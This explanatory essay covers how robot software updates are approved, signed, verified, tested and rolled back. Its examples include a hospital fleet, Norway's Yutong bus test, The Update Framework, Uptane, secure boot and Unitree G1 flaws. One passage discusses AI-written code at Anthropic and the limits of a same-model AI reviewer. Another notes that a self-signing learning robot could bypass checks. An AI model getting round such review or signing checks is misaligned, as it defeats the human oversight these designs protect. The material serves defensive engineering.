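Suppose a hospital has 24 robots that deliver meals, linen and medicines at up to 1 metre per second. Five changes are waiting:

- a map correction, because building work has closed a corridor
- a security patch for the wireless software
- a skill from an outside developer that lets the robots ride the lifts
- a new motion model that steers more smoothly around people
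- a safety-controller setting that shortens the stopping zone from 1.2 to 0.8 metres, so that the robots stop halting at narrow doors

| Change | Proposes | Tests | Approves | Releases | Installs | Can stop the installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map correction | Porter | Supervisor, who follows one robot along the detour | Logistics manager | Fleet administrator | Robots, overnight | Porter, supervisor, fleet administrator |
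| Security patch | Maker's security team | Maker's test team, then the hospital's technician on a spare robot | Maker's release manager and hospital's IT security lead | Maker | Technician | Maker, IT duty officer |
| Lift skill | Skill developer | Maker for compatibility, then the technician in one lift at night | Maker's safety engineer and hospital's patient-safety officer | Fleet administrator | Technician | Maker, technician, lift engineer |
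| Motion model | Maker's learning team | Maker's test team, then the technician on an empty ward | Maker's safety engineer and hospital's patient-safety officer | Maker | Technician | Maker, technician, ward manager |
| Safety-controller setting | Logistics manager | Maker's safety engineer | A second safety engineer and the patient-safety officer | Fleet administrator, once both have signed | Technician, in person, with the safety password | Anyone in this row |

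Either approver can also stop a change, and any member of staff can press the emergency stop on a robot that is behaving badly. One person can stop an installation, but the approvers must agree before it restarts. A false alarm delays some of the hospital's meals, whereas a fault that nobody felt entitled to stop could reach all 24 robots.

Four of the changes need approval from two organisations because each knows something the other doesn't. The maker can tell whether the lift skill works with the rest of the robot's software, but it can't know that the resuscitation team relies on lift 3, or that a robot stuck in the lift's doorway could delay them.

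The safety-controller setting shows why a second person checks a change. Suppose a loaded robot brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared. By the same formula as for the warehouse robot, it needs 0.625 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. A logistics manager who calculated only this distance would find 17.5 centimetres to spare inside the new 0.8-metre zone. But the scanner and brakes take, say, 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot covers another 0.2 metres in that time. It therefore needs 0.825 metres to stop, 2.5 centimetres more than the zone allows.

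As a compromise, the safety engineer could propose capping the speed at 0.9 metres per second. The robot would then need about 0.69 metres, so the shorter zone would work. The approvers would have to sign both settings together, since the shorter zone is dangerous without the speed cap. A real assessment would also include margins for worn brakes, measuring errors and people walking towards the robot, and a check on whether the new setting counts as a substantial modification.

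### An urgent patch at two in the morning

The two-person rule is hardest to keep for security patches. An organisation can keep it by letting one person act immediately to protect the robots while still requiring two people to change their software.

At 02:10 the maker warns the hospital that attackers are using the wireless flaw to take over robots. At 02:20 the IT duty officer sends the fleet to its charging docks and disconnects it from the network. Porters take over the medicine rounds. The duty officer can do this alone because the hospital has decided in advance that one person may restrict what the robots do.

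At 03:00 the maker releases a patch that two of its engineers have approved, one of whom did not write it. The technician installs it on the spare robot from a USB stick and spends 40 minutes testing only the emergency stop, the robot's response to an obstacle, docking and a trip with a full load. At 04:00 the IT security lead, working from home, reviews the results and approves the patch for 72 hours. The technician then installs it on the rest of the fleet. If nobody completes the full tests and renews the approval by the deadline, the robots go back offline.

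This procedure shortens the testing and keeps both approvers. It works only if the patch contains the fix and nothing else, because 40 minutes is far too little time to assess a new top speed as well. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on separate security updates will help once it applies.

If the second approver can't be reached by phone, the robots stay parked. A hospital that can't manage one night without them has a staffing problem that no approval procedure will fix. The hospital should also count how many of its updates are emergencies. If a third arrive as urgent patches, the emergency route has become routine, and either the maker is careless or someone is using that route to avoid the full tests.

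### The case for the maker

In the hospital, the maker and the owner both have to agree, which leaves open who decides when they disagree. Makers have a good claim to the final decision because they have the source code, the design calculations and the test robots, and with thousands of machines in use they see faults that a single owner might meet once in ten years. They are also usually held responsible for the product, and it seems unfair to hold a company liable for software that a customer altered.

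A maker's remote access is useful to owners too. Several Finnish cities run electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and some of the bus companies have cut their vehicles' internet connections for security reasons. A Helsinki transport official told the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset that this also ends remote diagnostics and may affect warranty repairs (*Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*).

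The weakness in the maker's case is that it assumes a maker who stays in business and whose interests match the owner's.

### The case for the owner

Embodied, an American company, sold a talking robot for children called Moxie for about $800. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through, Ars Technica reported. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so the robots would stop working when the servers shut down. Embodied then prepared a last update that let owners connect the robot to OpenMoxie, free server software that a technically minded parent could run at home. The company had to send the update while it still could. Owners were able to keep using their robots because Embodied chose to help them, and a company that ran out of money a few weeks sooner might not have managed it.

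The second case is a robot vacuum that the engineer Harishankar Narayanan described in a 2025 blog post, *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*. He noticed that his iLife A11 was constantly sending data to its maker, and he blocked the transmissions. A few days later the vacuum stopped working. Each time a service centre got it running, it failed again at home, until the warranty ran out. Narayanan then took the machine apart. He reports finding a remote command in its logs from the time it failed, and a changed start-up script that kept the main program from running. When he reversed the change, the vacuum worked again.

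This is one owner's reading of his own machine's logs, and it doesn't establish whether a person sent the command or an automatic rule reacted to the missing data. But if he read the logs correctly, somebody other than the owner made a lasting change to the robot without asking him and for no purpose of his. He could undo it only because the maker had left open a debugging connection that gave full control of the computer. An attacker with access to the machine could have used it too.

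Owners also have to plan for a supplier that is still in business but unwilling to cooperate. Lee Der-Horng, a transport researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, suggests that buyers ask, "if that relationship breaks down, can we keep operating?"

The case for the owner also has a weakness, because the people a robot might hit are often not its owners. The logistics manager who wanted a shorter stopping zone represented the owner. Many owners can't judge an update, and some will put off security patches for months because the machine seems to be working.

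### The case for the state, and Norway's buses

Patients in a corridor and pedestrians on a pavement have no contract covering the robots around them, so the state has a claim to act on their behalf. The state can also consider the risk of one company being able to remotely access thousands of machines at once, which individual owners have little reason to worry about. The best-documented example involves buses, whose update arrangements are much the same as those for robots.

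In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county, took two electric buses, a new Yutong and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands, into a mine to cut them off from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL could not receive updates over the air. Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, which gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), the concern applied to about 850 Yutong buses in Norway.

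Ruter's published findings establish that the maker, Yutong, had access, but they don't describe Yutong or Ruter's testers ever using it to stop a bus. Yutong says remote control of its buses is technically impossible, according to The Straits Times. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere'de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar view to Ruter's, calling a remote shutdown technically possible but stressing that it had no concrete evidence of one.

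The test is weaker evidence about Chinese makers in particular. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the German public transport magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, objects that the comparison bus was an older model with no online functions. A modern European bus might have given its maker the same access. Movia, which runs bus services around Copenhagen, later commissioned the accounting firm EY to assess buses from Chinese and European makers. EY found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Asian makers generally had lower standards, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). EY traced the risks to remote access, software updates and driver-assistance systems, regardless of who built the bus.

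Ruter's remedy gave the owner more control. The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could isolate it fairly easily. According to Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, last updated in June 2026, the company can now monitor and delay signals before they reach the bus. Delaying an update is a modest power, and Ruter may not be able to tell what every file does, but the delay gives the company time to ask about the update and refuse it.

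The same page also corrects Ruter's earlier statement that the cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet. Ruter now writes that they do send images over the internet, through a retrofitted system and only to the bus operators. An owner's inventory can therefore be wrong even after a study like Ruter's, which involved putting a bus in a mine.

The Norwegian government wants to go further. In August 2026 its transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, published *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper that proposes guidance and rule changes to make public authorities less reliant on buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. The ministry accepts that modern buses of every origin have the weakness, and it considers a Chinese cyberattack on China's own vehicle brands unlikely.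 It worries mainly about depending on these countries for buses. The Norwegian roads authority estimates that, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses will come from them by 2033. An attack on one supplier, or a supplier's refusal to send parts and updates, could then disable much of a fleet that Norway would need to evacuate civilians and move soldiers.

A firewall doesn't solve that problem, because a bus that nobody can reach remotely still needs parts and patches. Buying from other countries doesn't solve the access problem either, and Movia calculated in 2025 that avoiding Chinese electric buses would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year, according to The Straits Times. The Body Problem's *Designed In*, a commentary on Chinese robots in the United States, proposes the narrower option of copying the American rule on connected vehicles, which restricts the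 communications parts rather than the whole machine.

The state is also badly placed to judge individual updates. The Norwegian ministry admits it doesn't yet know enough to assess technical measures on the buses themselves.

### What the three disagree about

Part of the dispute is factual. Testers could settle whether Yutong's connection can stop a bus if they tried to stop one that way in the mine, with the maker watching. It would also help to know how often late patches lead to injuries compared with bad patches, and how often makers abandon machines that still work. Moxie and the vacuum prove that two kinds of failure can happen, but neither those cases nor a test of two buses can show how common the failures are.

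Better evidence wouldn't settle the disagreement among makers, owners and governments, because they also fear different mistakes. Makers worry most that a customer's bad edit will lead to a lawsuit. Owners worry that a working machine will fail, and governments worry that a thousand machines will fail on the same day.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to divide the decision among the maker, the owner and the state, so that each can block a bad change and none can force one through alone. The maker decides whether a version is fit for a given model of robot. The owner decides whether and when to run it at their site. The state sets limits that the other two can't waive, and it can order them to stop using a dangerous version.

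Refusing an update can be dangerous, so an owner who rejects a security patch should have to keep the robot parked or off the network until the owner and maker agree. A maker shouldn't be able to switch off a customer's robot just because the customer declined an update or blocked its data collection. When a maker closes, someone else has to take over its right to approve updates. The purchase contract can require the maker to deposit its server software, and the means of authorising updates, with a third party that releases them if the company fails. EY advised Movia to cover remote access and updates in its contracts and to make sure it could disconnect functions, for example by removing a bus's SIM card.

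### When software writes most of the changes

All these arrangements depend on people having time to review what they approve, which is becoming difficult at some AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers now ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

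These are the company's own figures, and they describe who writes the code, not who approves it. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on AI systems that improve themselves, explains that tools like Claude Code can merge code either after step-by-step human review or nearly autonomously. The 80% figure doesn't show how much code was merged each way. But if output per engineer rises eightfold and people spend the same hours on review, each line gets an eighth as much review time.

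Anthropic has responded partly by running a Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports. Such a reviewer can catch many mistakes, but it may miss the same ones as the code's author if both are versions of the same model. It would belong in the "tests" column of the hospital's table.

Robot makers may not reach the same proportions, and bad code in an office system is usually easier to fix than the damage from a collision. Still, suppose the maker's agents produce forty candidate motion models a month where its engineers used to produce five. If the patient-safety officer needs three hours to review each one, her reviewing time rises from 15 hours a month to 120, which is most of a full-time job. She can avoid this by accepting one release a month and letting the maker choose which candidate to vouch for. She would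 then be approving a model that nobody at the maker may have examined closely, so she should spend her three hours checking the test results and whether the tests resemble her wards.

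## How a robot checks that an update was authorised

After the hospital's patient-safety officer approves a change, each robot has to verify the approval itself, often at night and over a network that an attacker may control. It must check that the right people signed the update, that no newer version exists, and that the parts belong together. When the robot restarts, another chain of checks, called secure boot, should prevent it from running unapproved software.

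To apply the compromise from the hospital's safety review, a shorter stopping zone combined with a speed cap, the maker prepares version manifest 42, which includes both settings. Manifest 41, now in use, has the old zone and top speed. The approvers compare the hashes in manifest 42 with those of the versions they tested, and each signs the manifest with a separate key.

An attacker who changed one digit of manifest 42 would invalidate the signatures. But an attacker can also do harm by withholding genuine files. A robot that received the shorter zone without the speed cap could not stop in time. If manifest 43 later fixes a security flaw, a robot that never receives it will stay vulnerable. Signing each file separately does not prevent either problem.

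### Why a single signing key is a weak design

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, examined the update systems of popular Linux distributions, web browsers and other programs. Most of these systems trusted a file if one key had signed it, or if it came from a server with the right certificate. Someone who stole that key and could answer a computer's requests for updates could install anything on it. In many of the systems, developers had no secure way to withdraw the key even after they learned of the theft.

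In 2008 an intruder got into the server on which the Linux distribution Fedora signed its software. A passphrase protected the signing key, but Fedora's staff typed the passphrase on that server. Fedora then sent its users a replacement key in a package it had signed with the old key, which the intruder might already have had.

At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Red Hat believed that nobody had copied its signing key, because special hardware protected it, but the intruder could get files signed without a copy. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key, since the computer that receives the file can't distinguish the two cases. A robot maker that keeps its key in such hardware still has to control which people and software agents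 can submit files for signing.

### Two of three, or three of five

A threshold signature rule makes an update valid only if a set number of separate keys have signed it. The robot stores the public keys and counts the valid signatures, and two signatures from the same key count as one.

Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given key over a year, and that the thefts are independent. If an update needs only one key, and only one exists, the thief has a 2% chance of being able to forge an update. Under a two-of-three rule, the thief needs at least two keys. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of stealing exactly two is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98. Adding the chance of stealing all three, 0.02³, gives about 0.12%. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance is about 0.008%, or one in 13,000.

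People also lose keys by forgetting a passphrase or breaking the device that holds the only copy. If each key has a 5% chance of loss, the same arithmetic gives the chance that too few remain to sign anything.

| Rule | Chance that a thief can forge an update | Chance that the approvers can't sign one |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
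| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.1% |

Samuel and colleagues suggest that even a small project can manage a two-of-two rule, under which two keys must both sign every update. This makes forgery much harder than a single key does, but losing either key stops all updates. Adding a third key and accepting signatures from any two makes forgery slightly easier, but it cuts the chance of being unable to issue updates from nearly 10% to under 1%. That is worthwhile for robots that may need a security patch the same night.

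A threshold rule sets how many keys are needed, but not who must hold them. If the maker has two of the three keys, it can satisfy a two-of-three rule without the hospital. To enforce the joint approval described earlier, the robot has to require two of three signatures from the maker and another two of three from the hospital. On the same assumptions, the chance of forgery falls to about 0.00014%, but the chance of being unable to sign rises to 1.4%, because signing now fails if either organisation can't produce two signatures.

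All of these figures depend on the thefts being independent, which they won't be if one team holds every key. That team probably keeps the keys in one office, on computers with the same administrator, and its members receive the same fraudulent emails. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single break-in takes all the keys. The chance of forgery is then about 1.1% if an update needs two of three keys and 1.0% if it needs three of five, so the two extra keys barely reduce the risk. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key. They also recommend generating the keys with different software, because a fault in one key generator can make every key it produces easy to guess.

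The problem extends to the people who sign. Two approvers who sign whatever the same release program shows them add little protection against someone who has tampered with that program. Nobody has good figures for how often signing keys are stolen. The 2% and 5% are useful for comparing rules, but Samuel and colleagues say that this kind of risk can't be clearly quantified.

### The four roles in The Update Framework

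A threshold doesn't prevent an attacker from replaying manifest 41, which had all the right signatures when it was new. The Update Framework, a public specification that grew partly out of the same research, deals with this by dividing the work among four roles, each of which has its own keys and signs its own file.

| Role | What its file contains | What it prevents | What a thief can do with this role's keys alone |
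|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and thresholds of all four roles | Passing off new keys as genuine | Install anything |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file | Substituting another file | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Mixing files from different releases | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The hash of the newest snapshot file, with an early expiry date | Withholding updates unnoticed | Hide new updates until another role's file expires |

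The last column follows Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role "release". It applies to a thief who has enough of the role's keys to meet its threshold and can answer the robot's requests. A thief without the root keys needs all three of the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to install malicious software.

An automated process signs a fresh timestamp file at regular intervals, so its key has to stay on a connected server, where theft is most likely. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as a reason to keep the snapshot file separate, so that its keys can stay offline. Some projects automate both anyway. An intruder who breaks into the server then gets both sets of keys, and the targets role is the only remaining protection. This is why Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring signatures from several keys for the root and targets roles but consider one key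 enough for each of the others.

In the hospital, manifest 42 can serve as the targets file. When a robot looks for updates at one in the morning, it works through the files in this order:

1. It asks for a root file numbered one higher than its own. If there is one, the robot accepts it only with enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones, then asks for the next. The last root file it accepts must not have expired.
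2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
3. It downloads the snapshot file, whose hash must match the timestamp file. No targets file may have disappeared from the list or gone back to a lower version.
4. It downloads the targets file, which must have the version number listed in the snapshot file, enough signatures and an expiry date still in the future.
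5. It downloads the software itself, stopping at the size stated in the targets file, and compares the hashes.

If a check fails, the robot discards the new file, reports the failure and keeps running its current software. It can try again later, so one bad download doesn't prevent future updates.

### Old versions, missing versions and mixed versions

The Update Framework's *Security* describes a rollback attack as presenting a computer with older files than it has already seen. A robot that has accepted manifest 42 refuses manifest 41 because its number is lower, even if every signature on it is valid. The robot therefore has to store the highest number it has accepted somewhere that survives a restart. If the hospital decides to go back to the old settings, the approvers can sign them again under a higher number.

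Programmers can get even this simple rule wrong. According to Vulners' *GHSA 66X3 6CW3 V5GJ*, a copy of a security advisory, go-tuf, a software library that implements the framework, did not check correctly for rollbacks before version 0.3.0, so an attacker could make it accept older software with known holes. Even if a maker says it uses the framework, a buyer should therefore ask to see a robot refuse an old but properly signed update.

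In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps answering the robot's requests with genuine but outdated files, so no updates appear to be available. Expiry dates limit how long this can go undetected. If the timestamp file is valid for one day, a robot that receives nothing newer can detect the problem within a day. It still can't get the update, because signatures don't stop an attacker from blocking files.

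The robot's clock matters here, since anyone who can set it back can make an expired file look current.

Some engineers think regular re-signing is not worth the effort. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it by far the most controversial part of the framework and considers the threat it addresses "pretty narrow". That seems fair for many programs, because the attacker has to control the connection and have a use for the old version. It is less convincing for the hospital, because an attacker who can exploit a flaw in the robots' wireless software is probably also close enough to interfere with their wireless traffic.

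However, if the maker's signing server fails over a long weekend, all 24 robots will report a possible attack. The framework leaves the response to whoever builds the update system, and the hospital would do better to use an alert and a deadline than to stop its meal deliveries immediately.

The snapshot file guards against an attacker mixing old and new files. Suppose that the zone setting and the speed cap come from different teams, each with its own targets file. An attacker might offer the newest file from one team and last month's from the other. The robot would refuse the pair because the snapshot file lists the current version of each. But the maker could release two incompatible files on the same day, and a correctly signed snapshot would list both. The snapshot shows only that the files were current at the same time, so somebody still has to test them together.

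The framework also leaves installation to other software once it has delivered trusted files. That software must install either everything in manifest 42 or nothing. Otherwise a robot could install the shorter zone, run out of battery, and restart without the speed cap.

### Letting a supplier sign only its own files

The maker doesn't write the lift skill, so it may not want to sign every new version. The targets role in The Update Framework can delegate by naming another set of keys, their threshold, and the files for which robots should trust them. The skill developer's keys might cover only files whose names begin with "lift-skill". A thief who took those keys could threaten the lift skill, but a robot would reject a safety-controller setting signed with them.

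The maker can cancel the delegation at any time by signing a new targets file that leaves it out. The maker also remains trusted for the lift skill while the delegation lasts, so a hospital that wants the developer to agree to every version needs a stronger arrangement, such as a multi-role delegation, which requires several parties to sign identical details for the same file. The hospital could also use this to require its own signature alongside the maker's.

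Delegation works on a large scale but adds some overhead. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for the Python Package Index, a public store of code for the programming language Python, and gave a separate role to each of its more than 8,000 libraries. The file listing them all was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and it changed whenever any developer released a new version. In the same format, the file for a robot store with 100,000 skills would be nearly 19 megabytes before compression.

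### A second repository for vehicles

A public software store shows every user the same list of files, but a maker of vehicles or robots also has to decide which version each machine should install, because repairs and options leave the machines with different parts. Uptane, a version of the framework for ground vehicles, adds a second repository for this purpose. Its standard mentions medical devices and autonomous aircraft as other possible uses, and Uptane would suit most robots that contain several small computers.

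The image repository holds the software and the signed details of each file. People control it and don't change it very often, so they can keep its most important keys offline. The director repository is mostly automatic. It has an inventory of every vehicle and signs instructions for each one on demand, so its keys have to be online.

Suppose robot 17 in the hospital requests updates. Its main computer collects a signed report from each smaller controller that gives the file the controller runs and the file's hash. Each report also contains a number that changes every time, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The main computer signs the collection and sends it to the director. The director compares it with the inventory, works out which new files are compatible, and signs a list for robot 17 alone.

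Even a list with no files must name the vehicle. Otherwise, an attacker could record the empty list meant for an up-to-date robot and send it to one that needs a patch.

Robot 17 then runs the framework's checks on both repositories and compares the results. The file names, sizes and hashes must match exactly. Uptane recommends that both repositories also list the hardware that each file fits and a release counter that increases with each version. If a technician had replaced robot 17's front scanner with an older model, the robot would refuse a file made for the newer one, even if the inventory was out of date.

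An intruder who controls only the director can't make robot 17 install a forged file, because the image repository has no matching signature, and one who controls only the image repository can't tell any robot to install it. Uptane relies on the same independence assumption as before, that no attacker controls both. A maker loses much of the benefit if it runs both on the same account with the same administrator.

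Genuine files can also be unsafe in combination. An intruder at the director could order the new zone setting for robot 17 but leave its speed setting unchanged. Both files would be genuine and fit the hardware, and neither would be older than the one it replaced. The hospital can prevent this by putting the two settings in one file, or by having the robot compare the complete combination with a manifest that the approvers signed offline.

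Small controllers are another weak point. Uptane requires the main computer to check both repositories, but the other controllers need only have the correct time and check the director's signature on the targets file. Someone who had stolen the director's key and controlled the robot's main computer could install a forged file on a controller that did only this shorter check. The shorter check might be acceptable for a joint motor, but the safety controller should do the full one. A controller that can't check anything isn't allowed to receive updates over the air, so a technician has to update it in person.

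These checks don't protect the robot from a bad file that the approvers sign in good faith. Uptane explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package, break-ins at the computers where developers build the software, or physical tampering with the controllers.

### From installation to start-up

Robot 17 now has manifest 42 and its files. It parks, installs them and restarts, and secure boot takes over from the update system.

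Secure boot begins with a small program built permanently into the main processor. The processor also holds the maker's public key, or a hash of it, which the factory fixes so that nobody can change it later. The built-in program uses the key to check the signature on the boot loader, which starts the operating system. The boot loader then checks the operating system's kernel. Each program checks the next before starting it, so an altered program never runs. If a check fails, the robot should stay parked with its motors off.

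The learned weights usually load after this chain has ended, so the robot also needs a start-up program that hashes the weights, skills, prompts and settings and compares them with manifest 42 before anything moves. This program must itself be in the checked part of the system. At half a gigabyte per second, hashing a 6-gigabyte model takes 12 seconds. The safety controller has its own processor, so it needs its own chain.

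A robot that learns on the job will fail this comparison. It can discard what it has learned at every restart, or wait for an authorised person to sign the new weights. Alternatively, the approvers can list a separate file that the robot may rewrite, and the safety controller can limit that file's effects. If the robot had a key to sign its own weights, it could pass the check without anyone else having approved them.

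A robot that checks only signatures can still start an old version with a known security flaw. To prevent this, the processor needs to store the lowest version it may start in a counter that can only increase. Some processors have this feature, so a buyer should ask about it, and about what happens to the boot key if the maker closes. Server software deposited with a third party may be useless if the robot can start only software that the maker has signed.

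### Replacing lost and stolen keys

Someone will eventually lose a key or leave the company with one. If the key belongs to the targets, snapshot or timestamp role, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that lists a replacement. If it belongs to a developer under a delegation, whoever made the delegation signs a new version with the replacement key.

Root keys need more care because no higher key authorises them. A new root file must carry enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. In an example from The Update Framework, the first root file has a threshold of two signatures and the second a threshold of three, so the second is valid only with at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A robot that has spent two years in a storeroom can collect every root file it missed and check them one at a time, so the maker must never delete old root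 files.

An intruder may also sign files with very high version numbers, so that the robot mistakes every later genuine update for a return to an older version. When a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, the robot deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files so that it can accept lower version numbers again.

This works as long as the thief has fewer root keys than the threshold. A thief with enough keys to meet the threshold can appoint new keys for every role, and the robots will accept them. The Update Framework advises then assuming that the attackers have already taken over the machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". Somebody has to visit every robot and reinstall its software by a route the thief doesn't control. At 40 minutes each, the hospital's 24 robots would take 16 hours. A maker with 5,000 robots would need more than 3,300 hours, plus travel.

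Losing too many root keys leads to the same visits, but with some warning, because the robots keep accepting updates from the existing roles until the root file expires. After that, they reject all updates, including security patches.

The root file's expiry date is a compromise. Samuel and colleagues think several years can be reasonable, since frequent signing exposes the root keys to theft. But an attacker who controls the repository can withhold the new root file that cancels a stolen key, and robots may keep accepting that key until the old file expires. For machines that can injure people, a year seems a better starting point, with the replacement file signed well before the old one expires.

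### Software that bypasses the update system

A robot can check every official update and still run a program that nobody approved, if the program gets in another way.

*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) cites 2017 research by Cerrudo and Apa, who demonstrated attacks through robots' USB, network and power connections. It names SoftBank's humanoid Pepper among the robots with exposed ports. Attackers with physical access to a robot could change its behaviour or leave something harmful in place. The finding is nearly a decade old and doesn't describe robots on sale today, but the remedy hasn't changed. Firmware that arrives through a cable needs the same signature check as firmware from the maker's server, and a port with no use in normal operation should be locked.

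The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, had two more recent flaws of this kind. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that an independent researcher known as Boschko found ways to take full control of the computer that runs the robot's motors, sensors and cameras. Neither went through the update system, and several checks were missing:

- The robot's Bluetooth service accepted commands from nearby devices without pairing.
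- The maker's cloud service didn't check that a person requesting a robot's access key had any right to that robot.
- The Bluetooth service didn't properly limit the amount of data it received.
- The robot's AI chat software didn't confine uploaded files to their proper folder.

The Bluetooth service also ran with full control of the robot's computer, so one mistake in it could give an attacker the same control. According to Fakti.bg, an attack could have spread by itself between robots within Bluetooth range. Unitree paid the researcher $5,000 and has released initial fixes.

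Better update signatures would not have prevented this, because the robot never treated the intruder's program as an update. Secure boot might have detected a lasting change at the next restart, if its checks covered the altered file. It would not have detected a program that existed only in memory, which could keep running for three weeks if the robot went that long without restarting. Every service that can write files or start programs therefore needs its own limits. A robot can also use remote attestation to send a signed report of the software it started with, which an auditor can compare with the manifest.

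*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) presents tools that make it easier to turn on ROS 2's security features. Once these are on, a permissions file lists the message channels that each program, or group of programs, may use, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages. These features can stop a stray program from sending commands to the wheels, but they don't control which programs may be installed.

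The certificate that admits a ROS 2 program to the network is tied to an identity and contains no hash of the program. If somebody replaces the navigation program but leaves its certificate and private key in place, the replacement can join the network and send the same kinds of commands as the original. ROS 2 does not check the program against the signed manifest, so the robot has to do so before starting the program.

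## Testing, releasing and undoing an update

Valid signatures show a robot that its approvers agreed to an update. They don't show that the update works, so the approvers need test results before they sign, and a way back if the tests missed something. For a maker with many robots in service, a sensible order of work is:

1. Run regression tests, which check that the robot can still do what it could do before.
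2. Try the new version in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody.
3. Run trials on real robots in a closed area.
4. Install it on a small part of the fleet.
5. Monitor those robots against the results that justified installing it.
6. Install it on the rest of the fleet in stages.
7. Roll back, at any stage, if a serious fault appears.

Mistakes become more serious at each step. A failed regression test wastes a few minutes of computer time, while a fault that reaches step 6 may be on thousands of machines.

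### Accepting a change and releasing it

Zhou and colleagues separate two decisions that are easy to confuse. Accepting a change means keeping it, so that later versions build on it. Releasing it means permitting a robot to operate physically with it, under stated conditions and safeguards. (In the hospital, the approvers gave this permission, and "releasing" meant only making the files available.)

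A maker's learning team might accept a motion model on Monday because it outperformed the old one in simulation, and start training the next model from it. Customers' robots need not run it for months. But even a trial in a fenced yard needs a release, because the robot will move. That release might cover one robot in that yard until Friday, at no more than half a metre per second and with a technician at the stop button.

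The team needs evidence that a change improves on the previous version before accepting it. Before a release, the team needs evidence that the complete combination of components is fit for the conditions where the robots will work. A model that knocks over people's trays in 2% of encounters is better than one that does so in 4%, but it is still unfit for a hospital ward.

The distinction between accepting a change and releasing it matters most when software does the accepting. A robot that learns while it works may accept dozens of changes in a shift. If acceptance also counted as release, every change would affect the people nearby without anyone deciding that it should. A predetermined change plan, like those the FDA authorises, is in effect an advance release for changes that stay within stated limits.

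### Which earlier tests still count

Repeating every test after every change would take too long, and physical tests carry risks of their own. Zhou and colleagues propose working out which assumptions a change has broken, reusing the evidence that doesn't depend on them, and spending new trials on the rest. Put in plainer terms, their main checks are these:

| What changed | Earlier evidence now in doubt | What to check before relying on it |
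|---|---|---|
| The learned policy that moves the robot | Its safety record in the conditions tested | Safety in the old conditions and the current ones, including while it learns |
| The setting, such as from laboratory to hospital | Risk estimates made for the old setting | Whether the tests covered the new setting, and whether sensor readings and commands still mean the same |
| Sensors, motors or the connections between programs | Proof that a controller keeps the robot within safe limits | Sensor errors, motor limits, timing, and the robot's state when one program hands over to another |
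| The fault monitor or recovery behaviour | Its measured rate of false alarms | Hazards it misses, its response time, and whether recovery is still possible |

These checks are the researchers' own synthesis, and the studies behind them don't establish safety for every possible change.

The first row is included because a robot that has kept its skills may not have kept its safe habits. It might remember how to carry a tray, for example, but forget to slow down at corners. Zhou and colleagues cite simulations by Coursey and colleagues in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably preserve safety.

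The last row covers changes that weaken the monitor meant to catch them. Some monitors detect trouble from signals inside the robot's neural network, which retraining can alter. If the robot then keeps stopping for no reason, someone will want to make the monitor less sensitive. Zhou and colleagues warn that doing this only to reduce interruptions can hide a real decline in safety.

### Regression tests and simulation

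A tester first checks that the new version runs, uses the right file formats and connects correctly to other programs. Then the tester runs both the old and new versions on the failed cases that the change should fix, and compares the results. Finally, the tester repeats tasks that the robot could already do.

For tasks that affect safety, the maker should require a new version to pass every regression test that the old version passed. A higher total score is not enough. Suppose a delivery robot passes 180 of 200 tests and its new version passes 188. The new version may have gained ten tasks and lost two. If one of those two is stopping for a wheelchair, the higher score doesn't make the update safe.

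The KnowBody system, which Zhou and colleagues describe, keeps rules that depend on estimates of the robot's own body. When an estimate changes, the system suspends the affected rules until it has checked them again. A warehouse robot fitted with a new gripper could similarly stop using its learned grip force until it has retested it.

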